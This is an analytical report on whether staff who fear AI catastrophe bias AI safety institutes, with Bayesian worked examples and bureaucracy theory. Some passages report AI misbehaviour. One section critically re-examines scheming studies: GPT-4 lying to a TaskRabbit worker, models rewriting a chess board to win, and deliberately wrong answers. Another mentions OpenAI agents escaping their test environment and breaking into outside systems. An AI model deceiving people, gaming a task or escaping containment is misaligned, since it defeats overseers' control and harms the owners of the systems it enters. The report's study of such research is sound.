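# Do believers in AI risk bias AI safety institutes? Self-selected staff, their judgments and the remedies

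## AI safety institutes and how a belief can alter a judgment

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts organisations like Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

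The staff of an AI safety institute decide what to test a model for, how hard to push it, and when a result is bad enough to tell a minister. Some of them sought the work because they already thought that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This report calls them "believers", without meaning to disparage them. Critics suspect that an institute full of believers will find danger because it expects to. Defenders reply that people who take a danger seriously are the ones likely to find it, and others think that companies and politicians distort the findings far more than staff convictions do. No known study has measured the effect of belief inside an AI institute, so much of the evidence has to come from older agencies with a similar problem.

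### What the institutes are and what they can do

The British institute, usually called UK AISI, opened as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. Its job is research. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes work to inform policy at home and abroad and to provide technical tools for regulation, so that progress in AI does not take the country by surprise. An official page now places the institute in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, though in October 2026 the institute's own website still placed it in the science department.

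The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced a further £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

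The American institute is much smaller, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department created it at President Biden's direction as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure to national security standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. After several changes of director in 2026, the centre has no permanent leader, and it has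 stopped publishing its test reports.

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model or require access to the model first. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that UK AISI "is not a regulator". The committee counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the arrangement is fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days. The government had shown little interest in changing the institute's role. In October 2025, a question in Parliament raised the idea of binding regulatory functions.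 Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The EU AI Office differs in that it belongs to the European Commission, which has enforcement powers. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act dated these enforcement powers from August 2026. Older product regulators have similar powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration can issue recalls, require label changes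 and withdraw permission to sell for medical devices that contain AI. An overcautious drug or device regulator can therefore keep products off the market directly, while an overcautious UK AISI can do so only by persuading somebody else.

The institute has mostly written findings to persuade with. Its staff test a model before release and tell the developer what they found, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with exposing dozens of vulnerabilities. Some of its published work is close to plain measurement. In one comparison, the AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. A reader can still dispute the choice of tasks.

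The institute's advice to ministers depends more on judgment. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The next day Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee and set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness from developers, independent verification and use for good. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he names the institute as one source of this intervention, along with his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He had changed his public position partly because of the institute's advice, which most of his listeners could not check. A biased judgment could therefore do harm even though the institute has no power to block releases.

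### Who takes the jobs

UK AISI recruits from AI companies, universities, nonprofit laboratories and government. In mid-2026 its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once ran OpenAI's governance team, was its chief technology officer until the end of September 2026 and then became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and an earlier director, Ollie Ilott, had been a senior official in the prime minister's private office (Dunton, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, 2026). People also join through fellowships such as MATS, which trains newcomers in AI safety research and has listed the institute among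 its alumni's employers.

Ordinary government hiring did not suit this market. In *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, said the institute approached it in 2024 to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields. The institute has filled some senior posts through exceptions to the usual open competition. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, approved as a temporary appointment for 24 months, and its head of alignment, the study of whether AI systems behave as their makers intend. The American staff were also new to their posts. In March 2025 virtually all were still on probation, a status that covers recent hires and transfers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute*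 (2025).

UK AISI also pays less than the private sector, which is a reason to expect self-selection, where people sort themselves into jobs by what they believe or value. An engineer who could earn more at an AI company needs some other reason to work for the state. That reason could be a conviction that AI is dangerous, a wish to do public service, or curiosity about models that nobody outside the companies has seen. The institute's recruitment page describes an "ambitious and urgent mission", which presumably appeals most to people who already find it urgent. This evidence doesn't establish how many believers in AI risk work there.

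### Four ways a believer's report can differ

Suppose a believer and a sceptic examine the same model, and the believer's report is more alarming. The difference could have arisen in at least four ways, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the report alone.

A believer in AI risk may have a higher prior, which here is the probability a person gives to the claim that the model is dangerous before seeing the evidence at hand. Two people can interpret a test result in the same way and still reach very different conclusions because their priors were far apart.

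Two evaluators may also agree on the probability that a model is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Each has a threshold, the probability of danger at which they raise a warning, which depends on how bad they think the two possible mistakes are. A false alarm, which calls a safe model dangerous, might delay a useful model and lose the institute some credibility. A miss, which calls a dangerous model safe, might let the model help someone attack a hospital's computers. An evaluator who dreads a miss more will warn at a lower probability.

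The believer may also have searched harder for evidence of danger. If the first ten attempts fail, someone who expects to find a dangerous ability rewrites the instructions, gives the model better tools and tries again. A sceptic may stop at ten and report that the model could not do it.

Finally, a belief can lead to selective reporting. A believer may run the same tests as a sceptic and get the same results, but include only the frightening ones in the summary.

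### A worked example

Suppose a test has just flagged a model as dangerous, and the test is four times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one. It might, for example, flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply using odds. Here, the test result multiplies the prior odds of danger by four. A sceptic with a prior of 2% starts at odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and moves to 4 to 49, a probability of 4/53, or about 7.5%. A believer with a prior of 20% starts at odds of 1 to 4 and moves to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%.

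Whether either of them should warn depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let a false alarm do 1 unit of harm and a miss do *C* units, and let *p* be the probability of danger after the test. Warning is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected harm is 1 − *p*, and silence is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected harm is *p* × *C*. Warning therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *C*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10% and only the believer warns. If it is 19 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 5% and both warn.

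| Evaluator | Prior | After the alarming result | Miss costs 9 times as much (threshold 10%) | Miss costs 19 times as much (threshold 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | about 7.5% | stays silent | warns |
| Believer | 20% | 50% | warns | warns |

If 53 models have set off this alarm and the sceptic's prior is right, about 4 of them are dangerous and 49 are safe. Warning about all of them produces 49 false alarms, while staying silent about all of them produces 4 misses. If each miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the 4 misses are as bad as 36 false alarms, and silence does less harm than warning. If each miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the same evidence favours warning, because the 4 misses are then as bad as 76 false alarms.

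The example also explains why a single test often fails to settle an argument. If the threshold for warning is 10%, the sceptic will stay silent whatever this test shows. A second, independent alarm would raise the sceptic's probability to about 25% and lead the sceptic to warn. The believer started at 20% and would have warned without the test. Only a clean result, which would have cut the believer's probability to about 6%, could have changed that decision. With enough independent tests the two would converge, but several versions of one test, run on one model by one team, are rarely independent.

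### Which of the differences are errors

Evaluators who disagree over priors disagree about facts, and over a long run of models either 2% or 20% might turn out to be far from the true rate of danger. But while there is too little evidence to choose between the two figures, an evaluator who holds the wrong one is not reasoning badly. The fault lies in refusing to revise the prior or in counting it twice. An evaluator who expects danger can easily count it twice, by reading an ambiguous result as alarming because of that expectation and then treating the alarming result as new evidence for it. How often this can happen depends on how much discretion the test allows.

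The threshold for issuing a warning depends on a value judgment, because no experiment can show whether a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm or 19 times. An evaluator errs by substituting a private threshold for one set by people with the authority to set it. In Britain those people have not set one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept, and the first of the ten gaps it identified is the absence of defined harms and risk thresholds. Until ministers set a threshold, evaluators who have to decide whether to warn will use their own, knowingly or not, and nobody can say whether it is wrong.

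Searching hard is often just good testing. A model that completes a cyberattack on the fortieth try can complete a cyberattack, even though it failed 39 times first. Thorough testing also makes a clean result more reassuring. Suppose a less thorough version of the test in the example catches only 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model is still four times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. It lowers the believer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to only about 14%, which is still above the 10% threshold, while a clean result on the better test lowers it to 6%. A believer who tests thoroughly can therefore clear a model that would have stayed under suspicion after a weaker test.

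Readers can misjudge an alarm when the test can give false alarms and the report does not say how many times the evaluators ran it. The better test wrongly flags one safe model in five. If evaluators run it five times on a safe model, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 67%. For a dangerous model the chance is almost 100%. At least one alarm in five runs is therefore only about one and a half times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and a reader who assumes the alarm came from a single run will badly overrate it as evidence of danger.

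Selective reporting does even more damage. Suppose the five runs produced one alarm and four clean results. The alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four and each clean result divides them by four, so the full record divides them by 64. A minister with a prior of 20% who saw the full record should lower that estimate to about 0.4%. The same minister, shown only the alarm, would raise it to 50%. No prior, and no view about how harmful a miss would be, can justify that gap. A sceptic who left out a genuine alarm to keep a summary tidy would also be reporting selectively, but in the opposite direction.

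An institute could separate these matters by reporting every test it ran and how strongly each result supports the claim of danger, then letting ministers apply their own prior and threshold. Advice in ordinary prose tends to combine them. In its November letter, UK AISI told the prime minister, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Someone who put the chance at 5% and had a low threshold could sign that sentence, and so could someone who put it at 60%. The letter also said of present safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two readers could accept that statement and still disagree about whether it justifies a warning,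 since one may want proof of safety before a company goes ahead and the other may want proof of danger before anyone stops it.

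## The case that believers overstate the danger

In March 2024, four months after the United States founded its institute, VentureBeat reported that staff at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were threatening to resign. NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, was expected to give an important post at the new institute to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by reasoning and evidence, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. "At least two" anonymous sources said employees feared that these ties could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One added that managers had rushed the hire through without anyone knowing.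 The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had reportedly ordered it.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work the president had assigned the institute, including on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But he also understood the scientists' unease, because NIST was used to well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

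Christiano got the job and was the institute's head of safety after it changed its name in 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. VentureBeat did not report how many people had threatened to leave or name any of them. The episode is evidence that some government scientists distrusted a believer, but it can't show that he judged models badly, because he hadn't started the job.

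### How an institute could fill up with like-minded people

The NIST employees objected to one man, but the more general worry is that an institute hires many people like him, who then stop hearing objections. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described such a process in 1987. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations pick applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider held that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, *The People Make the Place Complicated*, 2008). He expected the resulting organisation to become ingrown and resistant to change.

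At an AI safety institute, the lower pay may put off applicants who don't fear a catastrophe, and interviewers in a small field may prefer candidates they already know. Alex Altair, an independent AI safety researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger. A sceptic who was hired might find the work pointless and go back to industry. This last step is a guess, because no known study has tracked who leaves an AI institute and why.

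Tests of the model in ordinary workplaces have had mixed results. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers within an organisation were relatively alike in personality. A sample that large would reveal even a small resemblance. Because the study compared managers at a single point in time, it also can't separate people who chose a workplace because they fitted it from people who changed after they arrived.

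*Do People Make the Place?* describes a more direct test of attraction, in which people received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is "only weak support" for the model. Neither study looked at beliefs about facts, so neither shows that people with a shared temperament would also share an estimate of the chance that AI will kill people.

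### A small field with shared funders

The evidence that AI safety researchers form a close community is stronger. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. A close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism also supports the MATS fellowship, one route into UK AISI. METR, which tests AI companies' models, began inside Christiano's nonprofit, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer warned of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the warning comes from a publication with its own ties to effective altruism.

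Other insiders have made similar complaints. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." People who recruit for the field have worried that some newcomers accept the risk without having heard a strong argument against it.

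Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle, and keep reading the community's forums after getting a job at an AI company. The same community would then shape both the student's values and what the student takes to be known. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand how the community mixes moral conviction with factual claims in order to evaluate those claims.

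*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study by Ahmed and colleagues that a tight-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation should have to publish its research materials and disclose how it tested models, so that outsiders can challenge it. That seems sensible, because the study describes how the community's beliefs spread and does not establish that they are false.

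The AI safety community's critics also work mostly with their own side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as bias and discrimination. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Working mostly with allies is therefore almost as strong an objection to the ethics researchers as it is to the safety researchers.

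### How concern can turn into a false alarm

The most detailed argument that worried researchers misread evidence comes from a paper whose twelve authors all worked at UK AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

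The apes' trainers were devoted to them and recorded their most impressive moments. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace also found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

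Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI research. OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-4 model included a widely repeated story that the model had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Another study reported that models often hacked a chess game they were losing. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the figure was 8%, and the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these may simply have been bad moves. A third study showed that models would give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers had told them to, but this could also be explained by obedience.

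Summerfield and colleagues explain the errors by suggesting that "concerned researchers may be naturally prone to over-interpret" evidence of rogue behaviour, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. This is the most plausible form of the believers' bias, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. But the team inferred the bias from the errors and did not compare worried researchers with unworried ones. Haste, or the attention that a frightening result attracts, could produce the same mistakes. The team also says it wants better methods because it takes the risks seriously.

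### Two complaints that need different answers

Some critics think believers' focus on catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Others think believers' alarm holds back a valuable technology. Both groups blame effective altruism, but they want different things from an AI safety institute.

Writing for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to multiplying a small, speculative probability by an enormous loss, because almost any present injustice looks minor beside the result. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and longtermists add all the future generations who would never be born. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as realistic, "logically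 every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". The 1% is also a personal judgment about something unprecedented, so people can't check it as they could check a coin's odds by tossing it many times. Loi and colleagues think the arithmetic also gives an "illusion of neutrality" to a moral choice, because dignity and basic rights are hard to put into the sum.

These critics also question who chooses the priorities. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the charge that researchers trying to align AI with human values are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who may overlook what matters to other people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the complaint to AI companies' published safety frameworks, which the companies designed internally without public deliberation.

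An institute could have all these faults and still report every test result accurately, because the faults would lie in what it chose to test. Even believers who estimated the risk correctly could neglect discrimination or fraud, because a small chance of extinction would still outweigh those harms in their calculations.

The complaint about innovation became a political campaign in September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could weaken the country against its competitors. He also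 suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the risks, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump called the idea that AI would take over "a hoax".

The main target was Anthropic. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo circulating in the White House, which they describe in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. In it, an outside political adviser to Trump wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the network's builders. Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement.

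The administration's argument that caution would let China get ahead deserves an answer. If it is right, a false alarm does more harm than believers assume, and an institute should need stronger evidence before it warns. Suppose a miss would otherwise be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, which means an institute should warn when the probability of danger is above 10%. If the race with China triples the harm from a false alarm, a miss is only three times as harmful and the threshold rises to 25%. Calling the danger a hoax is a different claim, because it puts the probability near zero. Reciting effective altruists' opinions on shrimp, as the adviser did, supports neither claim.

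Some critics on the left argue that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies (Williams, 2026, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*) or describe it as a justification for Silicon Valley's wealth (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*). If they are right, the same friendships and funders could make an evaluator too lenient rather than too alarmed.

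### Has anyone found a distorted finding?

No critic is known to have taken an AI safety institute's finding and shown that staff beliefs distorted it. Loi and colleagues mention UK AISI as a backer of a fund for research on controlling future AI systems, but their complaint is about priorities. The faulty studies that Summerfield and colleagues examine came from companies and outside researchers. Trump's officials mostly attacked a company and a philosophy.

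*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) traces the backers of an open letter by AI company employees to effective altruist organisations through past jobs, donations and forum accounts. The letter followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company whose systems the agents entered, disclosed this themselves. The ties may help explain who organised the response, but they have no bearing on whether the agents escaped.

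The institutes may still exaggerate the danger, despite the lack of an example. The American institute has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, so critics can't check its unpublished reports for exaggeration. When UK AISI publishes a study, critics could check whether its definition of dangerous behaviour also covers innocent mistakes, as Summerfield and colleagues did with the chess study.

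### Replies to the critics

Defenders say that ties to effective altruism are partly a sign of experience. Sella Nevo, who directed a research centre at the think tank RAND, told VentureBeat that the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security. Anyone with a long record in the field had a decent chance of having dealt with the movement. An institute that refused to hire people with such ties in its first years would have lost much of the available expertise.

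Concern about AI did not depend on the effective altruism movement. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. By September 2026 the worry was also common among the public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even an institute that hired at random would therefore employ many worried people.

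The most basic reply is that a person's reasons for joining a safety institute do not show that their conclusions are false. Someone who became a fire inspector after a fire at home can still be right that a building's wiring is unsafe. Where outsiders can repeat a test, they can check the result without considering the evaluator's motives.

An evaluator's motives matter more when a minister has only the evaluator's word. Suppose worry leads an evaluator to warn about 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. A minister who thought a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 28% after a warning. If the evaluator warns about every model, the estimate should stay at 20%, even though some of the warnings will be correct. An institute could estimate the false-alarm rate by giving its evaluators models known to lack the dangerous ability being tested.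 It can't check forecasts about unbuilt AI systems this way, so a minister has more reason to ask what the forecasters believed before they were hired.

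## The case for hiring believers

Worry about AI may lead an evaluator to exaggerate dangers, but also to look harder for them. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off in welfare offices, police forces and regulators. They ask why a government would knowingly hire officials whose views differ from its own, and their answers do not depend on the officials being right.

### Why caring more can mean testing more

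Suppose an evaluator has run the standard tests on an AI model and found nothing. An extra round of testing would add a 10% chance of catching a danger, but it would also mean late nights and tedium, a burden the evaluator rates at 5 points. The extra round is worthwhile to the evaluator only if they value catching the danger at more than 50 points. An evaluator who values the catch at 40 expects to gain 4 points and skips the round, while one who values it at 60 expects to gain 6 and runs it.

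These two evaluators differ only in how much a miss would bother them, but a higher prior can have the same effect. If the first evaluator still valued the catch at 40 but thought the chance was 15%, the expected gain would be 6 and the test would go ahead.

Whether the extra round benefits the public depends on how much the catch is worth to everyone else. If it is worth 100, the round has an expected benefit of 10 and takes effort worth 5, so an evaluator who skips it lets the public down. If it is worth only 45, the expected benefit is 4.5, and the keener evaluator who runs the round wastes some effort. The case for hiring believers depends on the first situation being common. Employees make all the extra effort themselves but usually feel only a fraction of the benefit, so ordinary staff will tend to do too little.

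A manager could instead pay a bonus of 11 for each catch, which would raise its value to the first evaluator from 40 to 51, just enough to make the test worthwhile. But unless somebody could check the evaluator's reports, the bonus would also reward reporting dangers that don't exist. Public agencies seldom have a measure of performance good enough to base pay on, so a lot depends on whom they hire.

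### Downs's zealots

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), the economist Anthony Downs sorted officials into five types by what they want. Climbers want more power, income and prestige, and conservers want to keep what they have. Statesmen are loyal to society as a whole, advocates to an organisation or a broad set of policies, and zealots to a narrow policy or idea. His example of a zealot was Billy Mitchell, who championed military aircraft. A believer who joined an AI safety institute only to prevent a catastrophe would be a zealot in this sense, while a colleague who would fight for the institute whatever it worked on would be an advocate.

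Downs set out the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Campbell (2013) reports in *A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature* that Downs held that either advocates or zealots dominate every agency at first, and that a fast-growing agency loses its zeal as more climbers join. If that is right, the share of believers at UK AISI should fall as the institute grows, though nobody is known to have measured it.

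Downs also explained why agencies recruit people who already share goals. Such agencies are easier and cheaper to run, and changing people's deeper goals after hiring them is risky and expensive. But he thought officials inevitably distort the information they pass to their superiors, and that biased officials propose policies that don't allow enough for uncertainty. A superior who hires zealots may therefore get more energetic staff but less reliable information. Later writers modelled this trade-off mathematically.

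### When an official should not side with the client

The economist Canice Prendergast studied officials who decide individual cases, such as social workers, tax inspectors and police officers. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, concluded that such officials should be biased, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them. Prendergast's 2004 draft gives the official's payoff as

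*w* − *d* · *I* + *v* · *B*(*A*, α)

The wage is *w*, and *d* is the personal burden of working hard. *I* is 1 if the official works hard and 0 otherwise. *A* is the official's decision, which is 1 if the client is granted a benefit and 0 if not, and α is the correct decision. *B*(*A*, α) is what the client gains from decision *A* when α is the correct one. *v* is how much the official cares about the client's welfare, and it is high for a sympathetic official and negative for one who would rather see the client lose.

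Hard work makes an official's decisions more accurate. Apart from the wage, an official therefore has a reason to work hard only if accuracy affects the client in the way the official wants. A heart patient wants surgery only if it is necessary, so accuracy helps the patient and a sympathetic doctor will diagnose carefully. Accuracy harms a tax cheat, so an inspector who dislikes tax cheats has far more reason to look closely than one who sympathises with them.

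The case for an unsympathetic official is stronger when clients can complain. Prendergast compares a client who can get harmful errors corrected to a customer receiving change from a careless shop assistant. The customer points out the mistakes that leave too little change and can keep quiet about the others, so the customer gains from the assistant's carelessness. The client has the same reason to prefer a careless official.

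Prendergast did not write about AI, but the theory can be applied to an institute by treating the company whose model it tests as the client and a clean report as the benefit. Some companies want to know about faults so they can fix them before release. Their interests match the public's, and an evaluator who wants to help them will test carefully. Other companies want a clean report whether or not the model has faults.

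Suppose a clean report is worth 10 to a company if its AI model is safe and 8 if it is dangerous, and both cases are equally likely. An accurate evaluator spares the company a wrongful warning when the model is safe but denies it an undeserved clean report when the model is dangerous. If senior officials correct 20% of both kinds of error, the evaluator's accuracy matters in the remaining 80%. The balance for the company is 10 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.8, or 1.6. Because the company gains from accuracy, an evaluator sympathetic to it works harder.

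If the company's complaints lead officials to correct half of the wrongful warnings, but nobody complains about undeserved clean reports and officials still correct only 20% of those, the balance becomes 10 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.8, or −1.4. The company would then prefer a careless evaluator, and the public would do better with one who doesn't mind disappointing the company. AI companies are well placed to complain because they know their products and hear UK AISI's findings directly.

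A believer fits this description only in part. Prendergast's *v* describes how an official weighs errors that favour the client against the losses those errors impose on everyone else, so it corresponds to the threshold for a warning. An evaluator can have a low threshold without a high prior. A believer who used to work at an AI company and still has friends there might also sympathise with the client, whatever they think about extinction.

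The theory also leaves out the fault that worries critics most, which is hiding results. Prendergast assumes that officials may be lazy but that a superior can always make them hand over whatever evidence they have. Without that assumption, an unsympathetic evaluator could work harder and then leave the reassuring tests out of the report.

### Who applies for the job

A government that wants staff with a particular bias still has to find them. If it could see applicants' preferences, it could hire those who have that bias. Prendergast considers what happens when it can't see them and has to choose at random from whoever applies.

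His answer is that applicants come from both extremes, because each person compares taking the job with leaving it to somebody else. Suppose a welfare office needs officials who will check claims strictly. It attracts people who are hostile to claimants, the applicants it wants most, because they get satisfaction from strict checking as well as a wage. It also attracts the applicants it wants least, people who think the rules are cruel, because by doing the job badly they can let through more claims than another hire would. People in the middle care too little about the outcome to take the job at the wage offered.

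At an AI safety institute, the corresponding extremes would be someone who dreads missing a danger and someone who thinks testing holds back a valuable technology and would do as little of it as possible. Several of Prendergast's conditions seem to hold. Evaluators have strong views and wide discretion, and the pay is lower than in industry. Higher pay would not necessarily help, because it attracts people who intend to do little work as well as those who intend to work hard. If pay is high enough for everyone to apply, the staff become a random sample of the workforce.

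There is no known case of someone joining an AI institute to weaken its tests, and Prendergast's draft suggests why such cases may be rare. Pacifists stay out of armies because they object to taking part. Taken literally, the theory implies that they would enlist, because a pacifist would shoot fewer people than the soldier who would otherwise serve. An engineer who thinks AI testing is harmful may likewise object to spending years on it. In that case only believers would apply in large numbers, so the institute would avoid saboteurs but get the one-sided staff that critics complain about.

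### Influence as a form of pay

Prendergast's official works hard on individual cases, but an institute also needs people who will spend years learning the job. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask who would do that for a government salary. They use "zealot" more loosely than Downs does, for any official who cares about policy, and "slacker" for one who cares only about material rewards.

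Their theory has a legislature, an official and two periods. The result of a policy depends partly on chance, and an official who has acquired expertise can allow for this in advance. In the first period the official's payoff is

−θ · |*z* − *y*| − *c* · *s* + *r*

Here θ is 1 for a zealot and 0 for a slacker, *y* is the actual outcome, and *z* is the outcome the zealot wants. The legislature wants a different outcome. Expertise costs *c*, and *s* is 1 if the official acquires it and 0 if not. Government pay is *r*, and a private job pays more in the second period.

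The legislature can't pay a bonus for expertise. It can only set the official's discretion, which is how far the official may move policy in either direction. In the second period it gives discretion only to an expert, because an official without expertise knows no more than the legislature does. An expert can avoid mistakes, which makes some discretion worthwhile even though the expert will also push the outcome towards *z*.

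A slacker gains nothing from this discretion, so never studies and leaves for the private job when the first period ends. A zealot may study and stay. As Gailmard and Patty put it, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots". The legislature can therefore have experts with an agenda or no experts at all. The neutral expert described in civil service textbooks appears only if the legislature and the zealot happen to want the same outcome.

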